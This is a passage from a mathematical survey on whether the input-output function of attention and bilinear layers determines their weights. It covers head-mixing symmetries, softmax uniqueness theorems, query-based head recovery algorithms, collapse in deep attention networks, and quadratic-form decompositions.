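The right-hand side describes another two-head layer that computes exactly the same function. More generally, we can replace the score matrices Sₕ with any invertible mixture of them and undo the mixing in the value-output matrices Oₕ. If G contains the mixing weights for the Sₕ, its inverse transpose contains the weights for the Oₕ. For 12 heads, these changes form a 144-dimensional family.

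Suppose that head 1 attends to names and head 2 attends to dates. In the regrouped layer, one head attends to both names and dates and applies O₁ to them. The other attends only to dates, applies O₂ to them, and subtracts O₁'s output for dates. Deleting the second head from the original layer would remove the effect of dates. Deleting the second head from the regrouped layer would leave O₁ acting on dates, an effect that the intact layer doesn't have.

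### What a rank limit rules out

A head with L dimensions can't have a score matrix of rank higher than L, which can rule out mixing the score matrices of different heads. For example, suppose two one-dimensional heads have score matrices S₁ and S₂, where the only nonzero entry of S₁ is the first on the diagonal and the only nonzero entry of S₂ is the second. If a and b are both nonzero, aS₁ + bS₂ has rank two, so it can't be the score matrix of a one-dimensional head. The score matrices can therefore only be reordered and rescaled.

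The limit helps only if the heads use their full rank. If the same two heads had two dimensions each, S₁ + S₂ would be an allowed score matrix, and the heads could be mixed again.

Shared weights also weaken the limit. If two heads have the same key matrix W_K, then every mixture of their score matrices has the form MᵀW_K, so its rank stays within the limit. The limit on O₂ − O₁ may still exclude mixing, unless the heads also share their value matrix. Some models share keys and values within groups of heads to save memory. In an unnormalised layer of this kind, the heads in a group could mix freely.

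Theorems on block terms make these observations exact. If we write the entries of Oₕ as one long vector oₕ, each head becomes a vector combined with a matrix of rank L, which mathematicians call a rank-(1, L, L) term. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* reports a theorem that generalises Jennrich's. It guarantees that the blocks are unique if

- no two of the oₕ are parallel,
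- the query vectors of all heads together are linearly independent,
- the key vectors of all heads together are linearly independent.

The proof applies the same eigenvalue calculation to two mixtures of slices. Each head now appears as an eigenvalue repeated L times, with an L-dimensional space of eigenvectors instead of a single direction. The calculation therefore gives the ranks of the heads, which need not be known beforehand. Any other split into blocks, even one with a different number of heads, has a larger total rank. In the example with one-dimensional heads, the original score matrices have total rank two and the regrouped ones have total rank three.

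A layer with GPT-2's dimensions can only just meet these conditions, because its 12 heads of 64 dimensions together have 768 query vectors in a stream of 768 dimensions. A researcher with the weights would need to check that two 768×768 matrices are invertible and that no two of the oₕ are parallel.

Other theorems relax some of the conditions. If the oₕ are linearly independent and so are all the query vectors, the heads are unique as long as no two heads (of equal rank) have key vectors that span the same space. A block version of Kruskal's theorem applies to heads of equal rank. It replaces the k-rank of the query vectors with the largest k such that every k heads together have linearly independent query vectors, and does the same for keys. For R heads, if these two numbers and the k-rank of the oₕ add up to at least 2R + 2, the directions of the oₕ are unique. If the oₕ are also linearly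 independent, the heads are unique too. For example, 12 heads with independent oₕ are unique if every seven heads have independent queries and independent keys. Without independent oₕ, the theorem would support a claim about what each head copies but not about where it attends.

When the oₕ are independent, only mixing can make the heads non-unique, and the earlier test for rank-one matrices in a span extends to blocks. The heads are unique if the span of the score matrices contains no matrices of rank L or less apart from multiples of the original Sₕ. For almost all choices of the Sₕ, this holds for up to (d − L)² heads in a stream of d dimensions. With d = 768 and L = 64, the limit is 495,616 heads, far more than an ordinary layer has. However, trained score matrices may not behave like random ones.

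We can also treat Sₕ as the long vector and Oₕ as the low-rank matrix, and it is enough for the conditions to hold in one of the two versions. Neither version uniquely determines the factors inside each block. These theorems also assume that the tensor is known, but the function of an unnormalised layer determines only the tensor's symmetrisation over the two modes that receive xⱼ.

### Softmax stops the mixing

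With softmax, the regrouped layer no longer computes the same function. Suppose a token attends to two tokens. In both heads, the first has a score of log 3, and the second has a score of 0 and a value of zero. Softmax then gives the first token a weight of 3/4 in each head. If its values in the two heads are c₁ and c₂, the output is 0.75c₁ + 0.75c₂. In the regrouped layer, the head with S₁ + S₂ gives the first token a score of log 9 and a weight of 9/10, so the output becomes 0.9c₁ + 0.75(c₂ − c₁) = 0.15c₁ + 0.75c₂. Without softmax, both versions would give (log 3)(c₁ + c₂). Adding score matrices adds the raw scores but not the attention weights, because softmax exponentiates the scores.

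Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that no other mixture works either. If several heads have pairwise distinct score matrices and their outputs sum to zero on every input, then all their value-output matrices are zero. The theorem holds for matrices of any rank, so softmax separates the heads even where a rank limit would not.

The full list of harmless changes follows from this. Suppose two layers compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. If a score matrix occurred in only one of the two layers, its value-output matrix would have to be zero, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. So both layers contain the same score matrices, and the corresponding value-output matrices must also agree. The layers can differ only in the order of their heads and in how they factor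 each Sₕ and Oₕ.

This argument holds only if each layer's score matrices are pairwise distinct and Sₕ and Oₕ have the full rank that the head's dimensions allow. Under these assumptions, Tran and colleagues obtain the complete symmetry group of the layer, which consists of all permutations of the heads, one invertible matrix per head between queries and keys, and another between values and outputs. In a layer of GPT-2's size, the invertible matrices have 98,304 free parameters, while the layer has 2,359,296 weights, excluding biases. An unnormalised layer of the same size could also have the mixing freedom if the ranks of its heads allowed it.

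The assumptions hold for all weights outside a negligible set. In *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) use the function f(x) = abx to illustrate why such exceptions are hard to avoid. If two pairs (a, b) have the same nonzero product, multiplying a by some number and dividing b by the same number turns one pair into the other. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the zero function, and no such rescaling relates them. In an attention layer, a head whose output is always zero causes the same problem, because its score matrix could be anything.

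### Merging heads that attend alike

Two heads with equal score matrices produce the same attention weights, so the layer's output depends on their matrices Oₕ only through the sum. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, use this to show that the parameters of a layer with several heads aren't identifiable in general. They study layers that return a single number for the last token. Each Oₕ then reduces to a vector vₕ, and head h outputs a weighted average of the numbers vₕ·xⱼ. If all heads have the same score matrix, we can change the individual vₕ without changing the output, as long as their sum stays the same.

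The positive result for several heads assumes that each head reads from its own subspace of the residual stream and that these subspaces are mutually orthogonal. Inputs confined to one subspace then isolate one head, so the layer's function determines all the heads up to order. But recovering the heads this way requires knowing a basis for each subspace. The assumption of orthogonal subspaces is strong, because nothing in the architecture keeps heads from reading the same directions.

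Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, show in a paper from August that the assumption is unnecessary. They put the layer into a canonical representation, as follows:

1. Merge all heads that have the same score matrix.
2. Give each merged head the sum of the original value vectors.
3. Discard a merged head if this sum is zero.

For example, if two heads have the same score matrix and their value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2), they merge into one head with value vector (1, 2). If the vectors were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the heads would cancel and both would disappear. Deleting only one of them would still change the layer's output, even though the pair contributes nothing to it.

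Two layers of this kind give the same output on every input if and only if they have the same canonical representation. So we can decide whether two sets of weights compute the same function, a question Bhattamishra and colleagues had left open. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, treat degenerate weights similarly in a more general setting. They regard a network with redundant parts as a copy of a smaller network, and ask whether the smaller network's weights are identifiable.

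### Why three tokens are enough

Kim and Kim prove that the outputs on inputs of length three already determine the canonical representation. Consider the tokens q + tu, q and q, where the last q is the one whose output we observe. If s = qᵀSₕu, head h gives the first token the weight

e^(st) / (e^(st) + 2).

As a function of a complex number t, this has poles where e^(st) = −2. Every such t has real part (log 2)/s, so heads with different values of s have no poles in common. No combination of the other heads can cancel the poles of head h, so its contribution must appear in the output. At most one head can have s = 0, and its constant weight can't cancel the other heads' poles either. When the score matrices are distinct, we can always choose u and q so that the values of s are distinct.

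Inputs of length two are not enough to determine the heads in a layer with several heads. Suppose two heads have the same value vector and score matrices S and −S. On an input of length two, their weights for the first token add up to one, so their combined output does not depend on S. For a single head, inputs of length two are enough if its value vector isn't zero.

The theorem also covers a layer that outputs a vector, because each coordinate of the output is a number of the kind Kim and Kim study. Together, the coordinates give all of Oₕ for each distinct score matrix. This requires only the last token's output on short inputs, which is less than the theorem of Tran and colleagues requires.

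### Recovering the heads from outputs

The uniqueness proof doesn't tell us how to find the heads, so Kim and Kim give a separate algorithm. It uses inputs with one copy of q + tu and m copies of q. Let rₕ be the exponential of t·qᵀSₕu, and let cₕ = t·u·vₕ. Subtracting the output for q alone leaves

R(m) = Σₕ cₕrₕ/(m + rₕ).

This is a rational function of m, with one pole at −rₕ for each head. Its values at m = 1, 2, …, 2H determine it completely when there are H heads. Suppose that there are two heads and that the four values are 7/4, 19/15, 1 and 29/35. The only rational function of the right form that fits them is

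R(m) = (5m + 9)/((m + 1)(m + 3)) = 2/(m + 1) + 3/(m + 3).

The poles at −1 and −3 give r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 3, so the scores are log 1 = 0 and log 3. The numerators 2 and 3 are the products cₕrₕ, so c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1. We have recovered each head's score and value from the sum of the heads alone.

To recover a whole score matrix, the algorithm must repeat this for d² pairs of vectors u and q, where d is the number of dimensions of a token. Each repetition returns the heads in an unknown order. Suppose the scores are 1 and 4 for u₁, and 2 and 7 for u₂. The head that scores 1 for u₁ could score either 2 or 7 for u₂. Because scores are linear in u, a query with u₁ + u₂ determines which. If it returns 3 and 11, then 1 belongs with 2 and 4 with 7. The other pairing would give 8 and 6. Similar queries with sums of the q vectors match the heads across all the remaining repetitions. Solving linear equations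 then gives every Sₕ and vₕ.

The method needs 2d² − 1 pairs of vectors, including those with sums. Each pair takes 2H queries, and one extra query gives the output for a single token. The total is 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, each at most 2H + 1 tokens long. If the vectors u and q come from a suitable random distribution and all arithmetic is exact, the algorithm recovers the canonical heads with probability one. For 12 heads in 768 dimensions, it would take about 28 million queries to find about 7 million numbers. If only an upper bound on the number of heads is known, it replaces H in the formula, and the number of poles gives the true count.

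Attention heads can still be recovered when a layer of ReLU units (which replace negative numbers by zero) follows them, at least if that layer has no bias terms. Bhattamishra and colleagues noticed that reversing the sign of every token leaves all the attention scores unchanged and reverses the sign of the input to each ReLU unit. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the second output from the first gives the output of a plain attention layer. Kim and Kim use this to recover several heads through the ReLU layer, with twice as many queries to the model as they would need without that layer.

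All these queries use arbitrary vectors as tokens, so someone who can only send text to a model could not run the algorithm.

### Heads that almost cancel

Kim and Kim prove that if each observed output is wrong by at most τ, and τ is small enough, then the error in the recovered heads is at most Cτ for some constant C. Both C and how small τ must be depend on the layer and the chosen queries. For instance, C grows when two heads have nearly equal scores on a query or when a head contributes very little.

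No better algorithm could remove this dependence. Kim and Kim construct a layer with two heads and one-dimensional tokens, so every score matrix and value vector is a single number. The heads have score parameters a and a + δ and value parameters μ and −μ. They attend almost identically and copy opposite amounts, so their outputs nearly cancel. If no token is larger than B in absolute value, the layer's output never exceeds μδB³. With μ = B = 1 and δ = 0.001, measurements of zero for every input would be accurate to within 0.001 whether a is 0 or 1. An observer with only these measurements can't tell the two layers apart, so any estimate of a must be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Making δ smaller shrinks the output further without reducing this error, so no single constant C works for all layers.

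Under the uniqueness theorem, heads are distinct if their score matrices differ at all. Nearly equal heads are therefore unique in principle, but small errors in the output can hide what each one contributes, which makes them harder to interpret.

Kim and Kim's experiments confirm that recovery is sensitive to small errors. With 180-digit arithmetic, their algorithm found every head in layers of up to 128 dimensions and eight heads, with errors below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They then rounded the outputs to the usual 64-bit precision, about 16 digits. With three dimensions and two heads, the parameter error stayed below 0.01 in 99 of 100 layers. With four heads it did so in one layer of 100, and with eight heads in none. All these layers had random weights, so the experiments don't show how often trained heads come close to cancelling. Anyone who already has the weights can compare the score matrices directly,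 without the algorithm.

### Position encodings

The layers discussed so far do not use the order of the tokens, but language models add information about position. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects the symmetry group. Sinusoidal encodings leave the group unchanged. They add a fixed vector to each token according to its position, which only shifts the inputs, and two layers that agree on all shifted inputs agree on all inputs.

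Rotary encodings, which many recent models use, shrink the group. They divide the query and key coordinates of a head into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each head therefore has a different score matrix, W_QᵀRₙW_K, for each distance n between tokens, where Rₙ is the rotation for that distance. An invertible matrix placed between queries and keys now cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the freedom between queries and keys from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The freedom between values and outputs does not change.

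The function of a rotary layer determines its heads. It also determines what each of the 32 coordinate pairs contributes to a head's scores, provided the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same score matrices at every distance. A claim that one pair handles nearby tokens and another handles distant ones can then be a claim about the function. With sinusoidal encodings, by contrast, a change of coordinates could mix the pairs without changing any score.

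Tran and colleagues also tested how much of the difference between separately trained layers comes from these symmetries. They took six-layer image and text classifiers with four heads per layer, and retrained only the first attention layer from different random starting points. Averaging the weights of two such layers usually raises the loss. Putting the heads in matching order before averaging left 62 to 91 percent of this increase, on average, depending on the dataset and the encoding. Also aligning the coordinates inside each head left only 7 to 12 percent. Much of the apparent difference between the layers was therefore a difference in coordinates, although a low loss halfway between two layers doesn't prove that they contain the same heads.

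When Tran and colleagues retrained whole models on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, the rise remained for every head order and random seed they tried. The models may really have differed, or the alignment may have missed some symmetry. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

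## What the function of a single-head attention network reveals about its weights

When each layer has only one head, that head cannot mix or swap places with others in its layer, which makes deep networks easier to analyse. Recent theorems describe almost exactly what can be inferred about the weights of such networks from their input-output function. The theorems cover networks made only of attention layers, with no residual connections, so each layer replaces the token vectors instead of adding to them.

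### One unnormalised layer

In a head with a dimensions, replacing W_Q with CW_Q and W_K with C⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible a×a matrix C, leaves S = W_QᵀW_K unchanged. Henry and colleagues prove that when S has rank a, no other change to W_Q and W_K preserves S. If the rank is lower, there are more ways to factor S. For example, if a = 1 and S = 0, W_Q can be zero and W_K anything, or the other way round.

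The function doesn't quite determine S and O, because an unnormalised layer gives the same output if we double S and halve O. Henry and colleagues prove that, for inputs of at least two tokens, such rescaling is the only way to change S and O without changing the function, unless the function is zero or S and O both have rank one.

The proof relies on the fact that polynomials factor uniquely, apart from constants. When token x attends to token z, the layer adds (xᵀSz)Oz to the output for x. Write oᵣ for row r of O and sₚ for row p of S. In output coordinate r, the coefficient of xₚ is then

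(oᵣ·z)(sₚ·z).

So the function determines the polynomial (oᵣ·z)(s·z) for every row oᵣ of O and every row s of S. If two rows of S point in different directions, their products with oᵣ share only the factor oᵣ·z. This factor gives oᵣ up to scale, and dividing the products by it gives the rows of S. If two rows of O point in different directions, the same argument works with O and S exchanged.

A single-token input would not be enough to determine S. The token can attend only to itself, so the output is (xᵀSx)Ox, and adding an antisymmetric matrix to S leaves this unchanged.

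These results also give the dimension of the set of functions that a layer can compute. With d input coordinates, d′ output coordinates and a ≤ d, the formula is

2ad + dd′ − a² − 1.

For d = d′ = 4 and a = 2, W_Q and W_K have eight entries each and O has 16, so there are 32 parameters. The formula gives 16 + 16 − 4 − 1 = 27 dimensions. The other five parameters correspond to the four entries of C and the scale factor.

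### When keys and values trade places

If S = q⊗k and O = h⊗v, exchanging k and v has no effect, as we saw earlier, because the output for token xᵢ is

h (q·xᵢ) Σⱼ (k·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ).

Every product of rows is now a multiple of (k·z)(v·z), so we can't tell which factor came from S and which from O.

Suppose that q·xᵢ = 1 and that the head attends to two tokens. Token A has k·x = 3 and v·x = 1, and token B has k·x = 1 and v·x = 4. The scores are 3 for A and 1 for B, and the output is (3×1 + 1×4)h = 7h. Exchanging k and v changes the scores to 1 for A and 4 for B, but the output is still 7h. A researcher looking at the scores would conclude that the head attends mainly to A in the first version and mainly to B in the second, even though the two versions give the same output on every input.

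With softmax, the outputs would be about 1.36h and 1.09h. Softmax acts on the scores but not on the values, so keys and values are no longer interchangeable. Henry and colleagues prove that the function of one softmax layer determines S and O exactly, including the scale factor, unless O is zero. If every token equals x, the attention weights average identical vectors, so the output is Ox, which reveals O.

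In an unnormalised layer, the rank-one exception has measure zero as long as d and at least one of a and d′ are at least two. But training could still favour such weights. Henry and colleagues show that the singular points of the set of functions, such as corners and self-crossings, occur exactly where S and O both have rank one or where one of them is zero. According to singular learning theory, training often ends at singular points. Henry and colleagues therefore suggest that attention may be biased towards extremely low rank, but they didn't test this on trained networks.

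### Reading off a softmax head

Bhattamishra and colleagues use the uniqueness of a single softmax head to develop a procedure for finding the head. As before, their model has a vector v in place of O. Given an input with one token x, the model outputs v·x, so d such inputs are enough to find v.

The next inputs have two tokens, q + u and q, with q last. If α is the weight on the first token, the output is v·q + α(u·v). For example, if v·q = 1, u·v = 4 and the output is 4, then α = 3/4. Since α depends only on the difference between the two tokens' scores, qᵀSu = log 3 in this example. Each input gives one linear equation for the entries of S, and d² of them are enough. For d = 768, the method needs 590,592 inputs in total.

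If S has low rank r, the number of inputs can be proportional to rd instead of d². The method also works when the output has small errors, provided the weights are bounded and satisfy a margin condition. The required precision grows only polynomially with d and the desired accuracy, but networks with several layers can require far more.

### Functions that no single head can compute

The products of rows also limit which functions an unnormalised head can compute. Suppose tokens have two coordinates and the output has one. The part of the output in which x attends to z has the form x₁f(z) + x₂g(z), where f and g are quadratic. For a single head, f = (o·z)(s₁·z) and g = (o·z)(s₂·z), so f and g must share a linear factor.

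If f = αz₁² + βz₁z₂ + γz₂², and g has the coefficients α′, β′ and γ′, a common factor requires

(αγ′ − α′γ)² = (αβ′ − α′β)(βγ′ − β′γ).

*Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) derives this equation and others like it for larger layers. No single head can compute a function that violates these equations. For x₁z₁² + x₂z₂², the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so any account that attributes this function to one unnormalised head is wrong, whatever weights it proposes. Two heads can compute it if one has the score x₁z₁ and copies z₁, and the other has the score x₂z₂ and copies z₂.

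A function can satisfy the equation even if no single head with real weights computes it. For example, x₁(z₁² + z₂²) satisfies the equation, but z₁² + z₂² has no real linear factors, so a single head would need complex weights to compute the function.

For tokens with more coordinates, there is one quadratic for each coordinate of x. Alexandr and colleagues prove that a head of dimension a can produce a given set of quadratics, if we allow complex weights, exactly when

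- all the quadratics share a linear factor,
- the factors that remain span at most a dimensions.

The shared factor is the value direction. The remaining factors are the rows of S, so the dimension of their span is the rank of S. If that rank is one, either of the two factors could be the shared one, so the keys and values can again be exchanged.

### Combined matrices in deep networks

In a network with several layers, we can also change coordinates between layers. For example, we can double O₁, halve O₂ and divide S₂ by four. The second layer then receives vectors twice as long but computes the same scores and output. Any invertible matrix can replace the factor of two, so a claim about the direction the first layer writes to may depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

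Henry and colleagues avoid this problem by expressing every layer in the coordinates of the input. For a network with D layers, they define

- L = O_D⋯O₁, the product of all the value-output matrices,
- Mᵢ = PᵀSᵢP, where P = Oᵢ₋₁⋯O₁ is the product for the earlier layers (and M₁ = S₁).

If we move all the value-output matrices to the end of a softmax network, each layer only averages vectors, using Mᵢ to compute the scores, and L acts once on the result. The changes of coordinates between layers cancel in Mᵢ and L. If the earlier layers erase a direction, neither Mᵢ nor the network's function depends on how Sᵢ acts on that direction.

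For unnormalised networks and inputs of at least three tokens, Henry and colleagues prove that the function fixes L and all the Mᵢ up to scale, under these conditions:

- L is not zero,
- every Mᵢ has rank at least two,
- no Mᵢ after the first is antisymmetric.

The scale factors of different layers can compensate for one another. In a two-layer network, doubling M₁ doubles the input to the second layer. The second layer is cubic in its input, so its output grows by a factor of eight, and dividing M₂ by eight restores the original output.

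Henry and colleagues conjectured that normalisation removes this last freedom, so that for almost all weights the function of a deep normalised network determines L and every Mᵢ exactly. They tested this on two-layer softmax networks with widths from 3 to 10, comparing the expected dimension with the rank of the matrix of derivatives at random weights. The two matched at every width, but this supports only local uniqueness. In January 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues still listed the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as an open problem.

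### Konda's theorem

Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, a paper from October, proves the conjecture for softmax and other real-analytic normalisers. A normaliser is the function that turns scores into positive numbers before the layer divides them by their sum. It is real-analytic if a convergent power series describes it near every point. The theorem assumes that

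- the normaliser is known, positive and not constant,
- inputs have at least two tokens,
- L is not zero,
- every Mᵢ has a nonzero symmetric part, ½(Mᵢ + Mᵢᵀ).

For softmax, the function then fixes L and every Mᵢ exactly, and the last Mᵢ doesn't need to satisfy the condition on its symmetric part. If the normaliser is an even function, such as 1 + s², reversing the sign of a score matrix has no effect, so each Mᵢ is fixed only up to sign. The assumptions hold for almost all weights, whatever the widths of the layers and heads. Rank-one matrices are allowed too, because their symmetric part is never zero.

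The proof starts with identical tokens. If every token equals m, averaging changes nothing and the output is Lm, which reveals L. Konda then moves two tokens slightly apart, to m + εz and m − εz. A softmax layer with score matrix M turns them into

m + εz tanh(ε mᵀMz ± ε² zᵀMz),

with the plus sign for the first token and the minus sign for the second. For small ε, the mean of the two tokens shifts by about ε²(mᵀMz)z. Half the difference between them shrinks from εz to about ε³(zᵀMz)z.

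For example, suppose the tokens are 1.1 and 0.9, and M = 1. The layer returns about 1.0110 and 1.0090. The mean shifts by 0.01, and half the difference between the tokens falls from 0.1 to 0.001. A second layer with M = 1 would therefore shift the mean by about 10⁻⁶, and a third by about 10⁻¹⁸.

In general, successive layers first affect the mean at orders ε², ε⁶, ε¹⁸ and so on, which lets us recover them one at a time. The ε² term in the mean of the outputs is (mᵀM₁z)Lz, and no later layer contributes to it. Since L is known, varying m and z gives M₁. We can then compute the first layer's effect exactly and subtract it, including its contributions at higher orders. The first term that remains is

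ε⁶ (zᵀM₁z)² (mᵀM₂z) Lz.

To find M₂, we divide by (zᵀM₁z)², which is nonzero for almost every z if M₁ has a nonzero symmetric part. If M₁ is antisymmetric, zᵀM₁z is zero for every z and the term vanishes. The last layer doesn't need to meet this condition because there is no later layer to recover.

The conjecture remains open for normalisers that are smooth but not analytic. Konda constructs an example in which the network's function depends on the scores but its Taylor coefficients at zero do not. The proof therefore can't recover the scores from these coefficients, although the function may still determine the scores.

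### When later scores leave no trace

Konda calls it collapse when a layer makes all tokens identical. Every later layer then averages identical vectors, so its attention weights are uniform whatever its score matrix is, and the score matrix has no effect on the output.

The simplest cause of collapse is a score matrix Mᵢ = 0, which makes every token attend equally to all tokens. With two tokens, a softmax layer also collapses whenever its matrix is antisymmetric. For example, if the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the tokens are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first token's scores are 0 for itself and −2 for the other. The second token's scores are 2 for the first token and 0 for itself. In both cases softmax puts a weight of 0.88 on the first token, so both outputs are (1, 0.76).

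Suppose a three-layer softmax network takes two tokens, L is nonzero, M₁ has a nonzero symmetric part, and M₂ is antisymmetric and nonzero. The function determines L, M₁ and M₂, because both tokens become the same vector, which still depends on M₂. But M₃ can be any matrix, including zero, and neither more inputs nor more precise measurements would narrow it down. To identify M₃, a researcher would have to look inside the network or feed the third layer vectors that the second layer never produces.

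Longer inputs can remove the ambiguity if the network accepts them. With three or more tokens, an antisymmetric matrix can preserve differences between tokens that don't lie on a line. For two-layer softmax networks on such inputs, Konda shows that the function determines L, M₁ and M₂ whenever L and M₁ are nonzero. For deeper networks, some cases that mix antisymmetric matrices with others remain open.

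Exact collapse is rare, but tokens tend to become more alike in networks made only of attention layers. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that without residual connections or MLPs, the token vectors converge to a single vector doubly exponentially fast as layers are added. In Konda's expansion, for example, the difference between two tokens falls from order ε to ε³, ε⁹ and ε²⁷.

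### How faint the deeper layers become

Konda measures how hard a deep layer is to detect by expanding the network's output as a Taylor series around the input in which every token is zero. For softmax networks with one, two, three and four layers, the lowest-degree terms that depend on the last score matrix have degree 3, 7, 19 and 55, respectively. Under the theorem's assumptions, the exact terms up to that degree determine L and all the score matrices.

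The same effect appears when the query and key matrices are small. We can measure the effect of the weights with the matrix of derivatives, which has a row for each output and a column for each weight. Its rank is the number of independent weight changes that affect the outputs to first order, and its singular values give the strength of these effects. If we multiply all the query and key matrices by a small number t, the singular values for the first four layers shrink like t, t⁵, t¹⁷ and t⁵³ as t shrinks, so halving t weakens the effect of the third layer's scores by a factor of about 131,000.

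Konda tested this on a three-layer softmax network with four-dimensional tokens, two-dimensional heads, and 96 weights. The freedom between queries and keys accounts for four dimensions in each layer, and the freedom between layers accounts for 16 at each of the two interfaces, for a total of 44. The true rank is therefore 52, the dimension that Henry and colleagues' conjecture predicts.

In double precision, the computed rank was only 40 at small values of t, using a test that counted singular values larger than 10⁻¹⁰ times the largest one. At t = 0.06, the smallest nonzero singular value was about 8×10⁻²⁸, and the 12 that belong to the third layer all fell below the cutoff. With 120-digit arithmetic, Konda could compute all 52 nonzero singular values, but the same cutoff would still have given a rank of 40. A researcher who relied on this test would conclude that 12 identifiable directions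 in weight space were redundant.

This also affects the kind of numerical evidence that Henry and colleagues gathered for their conjecture. Their networks had only two layers. In a deeper network with small scores, the same rank test could make the conjecture look false when it is true.

Noise in the outputs makes recovery even harder. In another of Konda's examples, a two-layer network acts on the numbers 1.5 and 0.5, and every weight is known except one number in the second layer, whose true value is 0.1. The second layer changes the mean of the outputs by only about 1.6×10⁻⁸. The typical error in the recovered number was 0.5 percent when the noise was a hundred times smaller than this change, and 131 percent when the noise was ten times larger.

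These findings matter when a researcher alters weights and watches the output. If the output barely changes, the alteration may be one that has no effect on the network's function, such as offsetting changes to the query and key weights. It may also change the function in a way that the chosen inputs and available precision can't reveal. Konda's experiments all used fixed, untrained weights, so they don't show how often this problem occurs in trained networks.

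### What real transformers add

Language models have several heads per layer, so the permutations and possible mixing described earlier apply. Most also use a causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, whereas Konda's theorem assumes that every token attends to all tokens. The theorem also does not cover the rotary position encodings that Tran and colleagues analysed for a single layer.

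Residual connections probably make the weights easier to identify. They pass their input on unchanged, so we can no longer change coordinates after one layer and undo the change in the next. Henry and colleagues expect residual connections to remove the scale freedom of unnormalised networks as well, so that the function would generically determine L and every Mᵢ. For networks with polynomial activations and no attention, *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) proves that residual connections break the continuous symmetries that exist without them, and that for almost all weights, only finitely many choices of weights give the same function.

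Residual connections may also make deeper layers easier to detect. Dong and colleagues found that residual connections and MLPs stop the tokens from converging to a single vector. The degrees 3, 7, 19 and 55 come from the rapid convergence in networks without these components, so they aren't suitable estimates for a complete transformer. Konda leaves the extension to residual connections, masks and several heads to future work.

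## Uniqueness theorems for bilinear and polynomial layers

Bilinear layers are simpler than attention layers in that the output for a token is a quadratic polynomial in that token's vector x alone. Hidden unit r contributes pᵣ(wᵣ·x)(vᵣ·x), and the layer adds up these contributions.

### What the outputs determine

If we can choose the layer's inputs, we can find the coefficients of its output polynomials, which give the symmetrised tensor. Let eᵢ be the vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. The output y(eᵢ) gives the coefficients of xᵢ², and y(eᵢ + eⱼ) − y(eᵢ) − y(eⱼ) gives the coefficients of xᵢxⱼ. In output coordinate k, the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is Bₖᵢⱼ + Bₖⱼᵢ. As we saw earlier, we can't determine these two entries of the weight tensor separately from the layer's outputs. With 512 input coordinates, 131,328 inputs are enough to find every coefficient.

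Two polynomial layers of any degree likewise compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this correspondence to define a similarity score for networks. In its simplest form, the score is the cosine of the angle between two symmetrised tensors. It equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, but even then the layers can have quite different hidden units.

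If we could see one unit's contribution alone, we could recover its weights, because polynomials factor uniquely. For example, x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² is the product of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, and its only linear factors are these and their multiples. The contribution therefore gives p, w and v up to scale, but not which factor is w and which is v. So the function of a bilinear layer can't support a claim that w is the gate and v is the content. In a SwiGLU layer, only one factor passes through a nonlinear function, so swapping them would change the output.

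The difficulty is that we see only the sum over all units.

### One output direction is not enough

To explain a single output, such as an image classifier's score for one digit, Pearce and colleagues choose an output direction u and combine the weights into a symmetric matrix Q with u·y = xᵀQx. Mathematicians call such an expression a quadratic form. An example with two variables is

5x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 5x₂².

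We can complete the square in 5x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 5x₂² starting from either variable, which gives 5(x₁ + 0.4x₂)² + 4.2x₂² or 4.2x₁² + 5(0.4x₁ + x₂)². Both use two squares, the fewest possible, and infinitely many other pairs of squares also work. If a quadratic form needs at least R squares, its splits into R squares form a family with R(R − 1)/2 dimensions, which is 130,816 for R = 512.

Products of different factors can mix too. For instance,

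x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + x₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − x₂).

The same regrouping works for any two bilinear units that write to the same output direction.

All the shortest splits into squares have the same number of positive squares and the same number of negative ones, and their vectors span the same subspace. The subspace an output depends on is therefore the same whichever of these splits we choose, though the individual directions in it may differ.

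*The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) lists the cases in which sums of powers with one output have fewer degrees of freedom than a parameter count predicts. With d ≥ 3 inputs, squares are an exception for every number of units from 2 to d − 1. Higher powers have only four exceptions in total, the largest with 14 units.

### What eigenvectors assume

Pearce and colleagues split Q with its eigenvectors. This method already appears in an earlier paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), *Weight-based Decomposition*. It relies on the spectral theorem, which guarantees that every real symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The output then becomes Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)², where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of vᵢ. In the example the eigenvalues are 7 and 3, and the split is

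3.5(x₁ + x₂)² + 1.5(x₁ − x₂)².

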